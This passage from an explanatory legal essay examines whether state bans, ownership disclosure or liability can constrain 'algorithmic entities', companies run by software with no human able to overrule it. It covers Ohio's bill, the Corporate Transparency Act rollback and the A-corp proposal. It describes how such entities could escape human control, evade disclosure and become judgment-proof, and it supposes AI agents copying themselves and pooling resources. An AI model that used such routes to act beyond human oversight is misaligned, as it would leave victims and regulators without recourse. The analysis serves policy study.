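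A law that does not restrict algorithmic control gives companies no reason to move, and AI Frontiers mentions none that has. The four laws therefore cannot show whether companies would move to escape a ban on algorithmic control. They offer slight evidence about the politics, because legislators are clearly willing to vote for personhood bans. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). But these bans do not lose a state any charters, and LoPucki was discussing laws that would.

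Bills in Ohio and Missouri come closer to testing LoPucki's argument. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar an AI system from serving as an officer, director or manager of any corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and would void any such appointment. It would also bar AI from owning or controlling property. Missouri's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* has a similar rule on company offices.

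Ohio's bill would reach only some forms of algorithmic control. Each of the paired companies can name the other as its manager without appointing an AI system to any role, so the ban would apply only if a court found that the program "serves" in a similar role. The bill assigns property associated with an AI system to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, but "person" includes companies, so that person could be the algorithmic entity itself. As written, the bill covers companies from anywhere, but the internal affairs doctrine would incline an Ohio court to let Delaware decide who may manage a Delaware company. The bill's rules on harm, which make whoever owns or uses an AI system responsible for the damage it does, have a better chance of working. A state can apply such rules to a company without regulating how the company is governed.

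None of the bills on AI managers had become law by September 2026. Ohio's was still in committee in April, according to the Ohio House of Representatives. This only weakly supports the political answer, because most bills stall and there is little sign that anyone stalled these to protect charter sales. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on all the bills, reports virtually no organised opposition to them.

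*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also reports that many of the bills share almost identical text and that their backers coordinated across state lines. The states are therefore not deciding independently, which makes a ban in every state somewhat more likely than if they were. But none of the four states that have acted is a leading seller of charters. If forty states adopted Ohio's bill and Delaware did not, a founder could still get a charter in Delaware.

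Other governments have invited algorithmic management. In 2021 Wyoming passed a law for decentralised autonomous organisations, groups that run at least partly on blockchain programs known as smart contracts. The law allowed an LLC to put such a program in charge of its management, which is why Bayern saw it as close to a safe harbour. As passed, however, it required that the smart contracts be capable of being updated, and if a human can make the updates, the company falls outside LoPucki's definition of an algorithmic entity. The Marshall Islands passed a law for similar organisations in 2022. Even so, a small state and a small country wrote company law for a new kind of customer, much as a theory of charter competition would predict.

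In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Rhee (2024) proposes a compromise between banning AI managers and allowing them in every firm. Once AI has self-awareness and general intelligence, the law could recognise it as a person and let it manage private firms that are not corporations, such as LLCs and partnerships. Corporations would keep human managers because their failures can do more damage. Rhee argues that existing law already makes this distinction, since it requires corporate directors to be human but lets other legal persons manage LLCs.

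Rhee would let AI manage private LLCs but not corporations. Delaware chartered LoPucki's BA 230 Corporation with an LLC in place of a board, which suggests that this limit is easier to get around than Rhee thinks. The limit would also work only if every state kept it, since a single state that allowed AI-managed corporations could charter them for the whole country. And Bayern's designs use private LLCs, which the limit does not cover. Rhee would add conditions, including federal registration, capital requirements and rules for removing AI managers. Federal registration is the most likely of these to withstand competition among the states, because a company could not escape it by moving from Ohio to Delaware, though it might by moving to the Cayman Islands.

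## Could ownership disclosure or lawsuits work where a ban fails?

Governments can require companies to name their owners, and courts can award damages to people a company injures. Either tool might work where a ban would not, because neither requires a government to decide who may run a company. LoPucki doubted both. He had published his doubts about lawsuits in 1996, long before he wrote about algorithmic entities.

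### The choice between admitting and lying

A beneficial owner is the human who owns or controls a company, directly or through other companies. If every company had to name one, LoPucki argues, an algorithmic entity would have to disclose that a program controlled it or falsely name a human. Even a false name would give investigators someone to question. LoPucki cites investigators who report that front men usually confess when the police pursue them.

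The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines a beneficial owner as a natural person, so its standard makes no provision for an entity without a human owner. *The Puppet Masters* (2011), a study LoPucki quotes on how corrupt officials hide assets, gives the reasoning: some person always controls a company that owns another company, so the chain of owners must end in a human. In Bayern's paired LLCs, each company owns the other, so there would be no human to name on the form, even if it were filled in truthfully.

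Under European Union law, a company that cannot identify a beneficial owner must name its senior managers instead. An algorithmic entity with a human nominee as its manager could truthfully name that person, and its register entry would look normal. To detect these entities, a disclosure form would need a different question, such as whether any human can overrule the software that makes the company's decisions.

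### What registers and providers checked

When LoPucki wrote his paper, probably no American state required companies to disclose their beneficial owners. Delaware's register might name the person who filed the papers, the agent who accepts legal documents and perhaps a director, but none of them had to know who was behind the company. LoPucki filed a 2016 tax report for BA 230 Corporation, the company with no board, without naming a director. Delaware accepted the payment and still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017.

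International standards place some of the checking on corporate service providers, the businesses that form companies for clients. A team led by the political scientist J. C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 providers in 181 countries. Almost half did not ask for government-issued photo identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier experiment, Sharman approached 54 providers in 22 countries. Of the 45 that gave valid replies, 17 would form a company without independent proof of identity, but only two of those would also supply an anonymous bank account.

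The experiments measured how providers respond to an enquiry, so they are poor evidence of how many anonymous companies exist. But they support LoPucki's conclusion that a founder turned away by one provider could probably find another. LoPucki adds that stricter providers would not have solved the problem, since founders could deal directly with governments, which asked for less. The result on bank accounts is more encouraging because a company that wants to trade openly usually needs a bank, but it comes from only 17 providers.

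### The Corporate Transparency Act

LoPucki thought an American disclosure law had little chance. Bills had been before Congress for nearly a decade, and *Algorithmic Entities* cites a 2016 forecast that gave one of them a 1 per cent chance of passing. LoPucki's explanation was that American states led the world market in anonymous companies, and many customers were unwilling to disclose their ownership.

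Congress nonetheless enacted the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz describe the resulting reporting rule in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. From January 2024, it required about 32 million companies to name their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. The rule covered companies formed in the United States and foreign companies registered to do business there, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its charter from Ohio to Delaware.

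Courts issued nationwide injunctions against the rule in late 2024 and early 2025, and on 2 March 2025 the Treasury suspended enforcement against US citizens and domestic companies. Later that month it exempted every company formed in the United States, which left only about 20,000 foreign companies subject to the rule. In August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported. Foreign companies no longer have to report their American owners either, so a foreign company that lists no owners might have only American owners or no owners at all.

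The Act itself remains law. According to the Federal Register (2025), it allows the Treasury to exempt a class of companies if reporting by that class would not serve the public interest and the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree in writing. A later administration could therefore withdraw the exemption. Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told* reports that a small-business association asked the Supreme Court to strike down the Act for that reason. On 5 October 2026, the court declined to hear two constitutional challenges, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*.

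Three weeks later the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to restore reporting. The Treasury exempted 99.9 per cent of businesses, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). The states also want the court to stop the deletion, which they argue would violate federal record-keeping rules. FinCEN was coordinating the deletion with the National Archives, according to Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the exemptions stay in force during the case and that it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

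### Did charter competition cause the reversal?

The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) justifies ending the requirement as relief for small businesses, and President Trump had called it "outrageous and invasive", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. Charter competition is therefore not the obvious explanation. LoPucki had dismissed complaints about cost, arguing that most companies have a single beneficial owner and that collecting a name would hardly slow an incorporation. But FinCEN estimated the cost at nearly $30 billion and more than 150 million hours over the first two years, a figure cited in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*. Spread over 32.6 million businesses, that comes to about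 $920 and four and a half hours each. The burden is small for one company, but it gave a very large number of voters a reason to object.

The states also did not split by whether they sell charters. More than two dozen Republican attorneys general argued that the power to regulate corporations belongs to the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). Delaware and Nevada, which both sell charters to outsiders, are among the states suing to bring reporting back. Delaware had opposed an earlier disclosure bill, but the lawsuit is only partial evidence that it has changed its position, because its attorney general prosecutes crime and does not sell charters. A national reporting duty also would not put Delaware at a disadvantage against Texas, since it would apply equally in both states.

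LoPucki appears to have been wrong about what Congress would pass and right that disclosure requirements would be hard to keep in place, though mostly for reasons other than charter competition. Competition better explains why the states had not collected ownership information themselves. New York is an exception. Its LLC Transparency Act, the first state law of its kind, is in force, but Pillsbury (2026) describes its scope as more limited than the state initially intended.

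The exemption also makes the United States more attractive to founders who want to avoid disclosure, because they can now avoid naming an owner to the Treasury by choosing an American charter over a foreign one. The theory of charter competition would predict this outcome, even if the government had a different motive for the exemption.

### Registers in Europe and checks at banks

The European Union has kept its registers of beneficial owners, whereas the US Treasury has stopped collecting most of this information. A 2015 directive required every member state to collect it and make it available to the authorities, and a 2018 amendment opened the registers to the public. The European Court of Justice struck down general public access in November 2022 because it intruded too far on privacy.

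One directive binds all EU members, so none can legally attract companies by offering secrecy. This is strong evidence that a group of governments can remove anonymity even when it is deeply rooted. It does not answer LoPucki's objection that a company can form in a country outside the group and do business inside it.

Bank checks answer that objection better. American banks must still collect ownership information when a company opens an account, wherever the company was formed, so an entity cannot avoid the check by migrating to another jurisdiction. Bisanz and colleagues report that FinCEN considers this check important, although the law requires FinCEN to revise the rule. An algorithmic entity could avoid banks by holding digital currency, but it would have to give up some ordinary commerce.

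### Lawsuits against companies with nothing to lose

With disclosure, a victim would know whom to sue, but the defendant might still be unable to pay. In *The Death of Liability* (1996), LoPucki predicted that damages awards would lose most of their effect because businesses were learning to become judgment-proof, keeping too little property within creditors' reach to pay a judgment. LoPucki compared the liability system to a poker game in which players can win without putting chips in the pot.

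A court enforces a damages award by taking property, but it can take only what the debtor owns, only within the court's territory, and generally only after the victim has won. A secured lender, who has a prior claim on particular assets, is paid from those assets before the victim. LoPucki argued that the system depends on these principles, so legislatures cannot easily change them, but each one leaves a gap. A company can borrow against its assets until little remains for anyone else. It can split ownership, so that one company runs a dangerous business and another owns the valuable property. It can also keep wealth in a foreign haven that the court's orders do not reach.

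Suppose a firm has assets worth $10 million and owes $9 million to a bank that has security over all of them. The firm injures someone and loses a $5 million lawsuit. The bank takes its $9 million first, so the victim can collect at most $1 million of the award. If other unsecured creditors are owed another $5 million, and they and the victim split the remaining $1 million equally, the victim gets $500,000.

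The example leaves out what happened to the $9 million the bank lent. If the firm had kept it as cash on top of the $10 million, it could pay everyone. Secured debt prevents the victim from collecting only when the firm has spent the loan, lost it, or transferred it to others, such as its owners.

LoPucki thought judgment-proof structures had always been possible, but that lawyers' fees, record-keeping and concern for reputation had deterred large businesses from using them. Computers made the records cheap, and each respectable company that adopted such a structure made it easier for its competitors to follow. This threatened people with injury claims and governments enforcing statutes. Parties to a contract can protect themselves, as banks do when they make the owners of a small company personally guarantee its loans.

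James White, a commercial law scholar at the University of Michigan, answered with financial data on public companies in *Corporate Judgment Proofing* (1998). He found little sign that these companies were taking on secured debt in the way the theory suggested. LoPucki defended the theory in a rejoinder, *Virtual Judgment Proofing* (1998). White's evidence counts against the claim of a trend, but figures for a whole corporate group cannot show which company within it owns the assets. They are therefore a better test of secured borrowing than of whether ownership is split among companies.

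Steven Schwarcz of Duke University argued in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* (1999) that companies dealing with unrelated parties usually have no good reason to make themselves judgment proof, because an outside lender or buyer pays for what it receives and will want compensation for any extra risk. LoPucki replied in *The Irrefutable Logic of Judgment Proofing* (1999) that the arrangement can still be profitable, because the loss falls on future victims who are not part of the bargain. LoPucki's argument is stronger where victims are strangers to the company, while Schwarcz's is stronger where most of a firm's creditors are suppliers and lenders, who can raise their prices.

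Liability has not died in the thirty years since. Large companies still pay large awards, and courts have resisted some attempts to separate a business from its debts. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved its liabilities for talc products into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy. A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2023 because the subsidiary, which its parent had promised to fund, was not in financial distress. Two later attempts to resolve the talc claims through bankruptcy also failed.

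But companies do respond when the law limits their liability. Pat Akey and Ian Appel, in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), studied a Supreme Court decision that gave parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 per cent. So LoPucki identified a real incentive but greatly overestimated how fast businesses would act on it.

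### What this implies for algorithmic entities

*Algorithmic Entities* cites the 1996 article for its method of looking for the few stable principles beneath a legal system's rules. Any closer link between the two works is an inference. LoPucki described prison and liability as the two main ways governments enforce law. A program cannot go to prison, so governments would have to rely almost entirely on liability to enforce law against an algorithmic entity, and LoPucki thought the liability system was failing.

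White's evidence is less reassuring for algorithmic entities than for ordinary businesses, because it came from companies whose managers had reputations to protect, and concern for reputation need not restrain a program. But an algorithmic entity would have nobody to guarantee its loans, so a bank might refuse to lend to it or demand more security. Splitting assets among several companies would therefore work better for it than heavy borrowing.

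One remedy LoPucki considered in 1996, making shareholders pay their company's debts, would achieve nothing against an entity without shareholders. Compulsory insurance or a minimum level of assets looks more promising. A host jurisdiction could demand either from any company with local operations. LoPucki thought modest requirements of this kind might preserve liability, but only in a much weaker form.

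### Giving AI a company on purpose

Some scholars now want the law to put AI in charge of companies so that liability can reach it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that it is hard to identify which AI caused a harm when agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. They propose an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An A-corp need not be an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense, because its owners might keep the power to replace the AI systems.

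Every A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and an action would legally count as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. Because the law would require every A-corp to have identifiable human owners, the certificate would link an AI's action to a responsible human. Arbel and colleagues call this link "thin" identity.

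They also want "thick" identity, the ability to identify an AI agent that lasts over time and has consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm. They argue that an AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and that an A-corp would hold both. Its managers would therefore share control only with systems whose goals matched theirs, and badly organised A-corps would run out of money. The survivors would behave like single agents and avoid harm that might cost them damages.

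LoPucki and Arbel and colleagues all expect a program to treat resources as a means to its ends, but they disagree about how much the threat of losing those resources would restrain it. LoPucki expects little restraint because programs are easy to copy, whereas Arbel and colleagues expect a well-run A-corp to protect its assets. Their account may have a problem if the 1996 argument also applies here, which is an inference. Competition might favour the A-corps that kept the fewest assets within reach of a court, for example by renting their computing power from another company. The proposal would work better if A-corps had to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of capital.

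Charter competition would cause trouble earlier. If A-corps were optional, a founder who disliked the certificate or the owner's responsibility could put a program in charge of an ordinary LLC instead. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and discuss legal mandates. A single state's mandate would face the same problem as a single state's ban, and states that sold A-corp charters would have a reason to relax ownership checks.

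A rule about transactions would be harder to avoid. If American courts refused to enforce any contract that an AI made without a valid certificate, and banks refused to open accounts without one, a company would gain little by forming in the Cayman Islands. Congress could apply such a rule in every state. The rule would still need a reliable register of the humans behind A-corps, but the Treasury has stopped collecting that information about American companies and plans to delete what it has.
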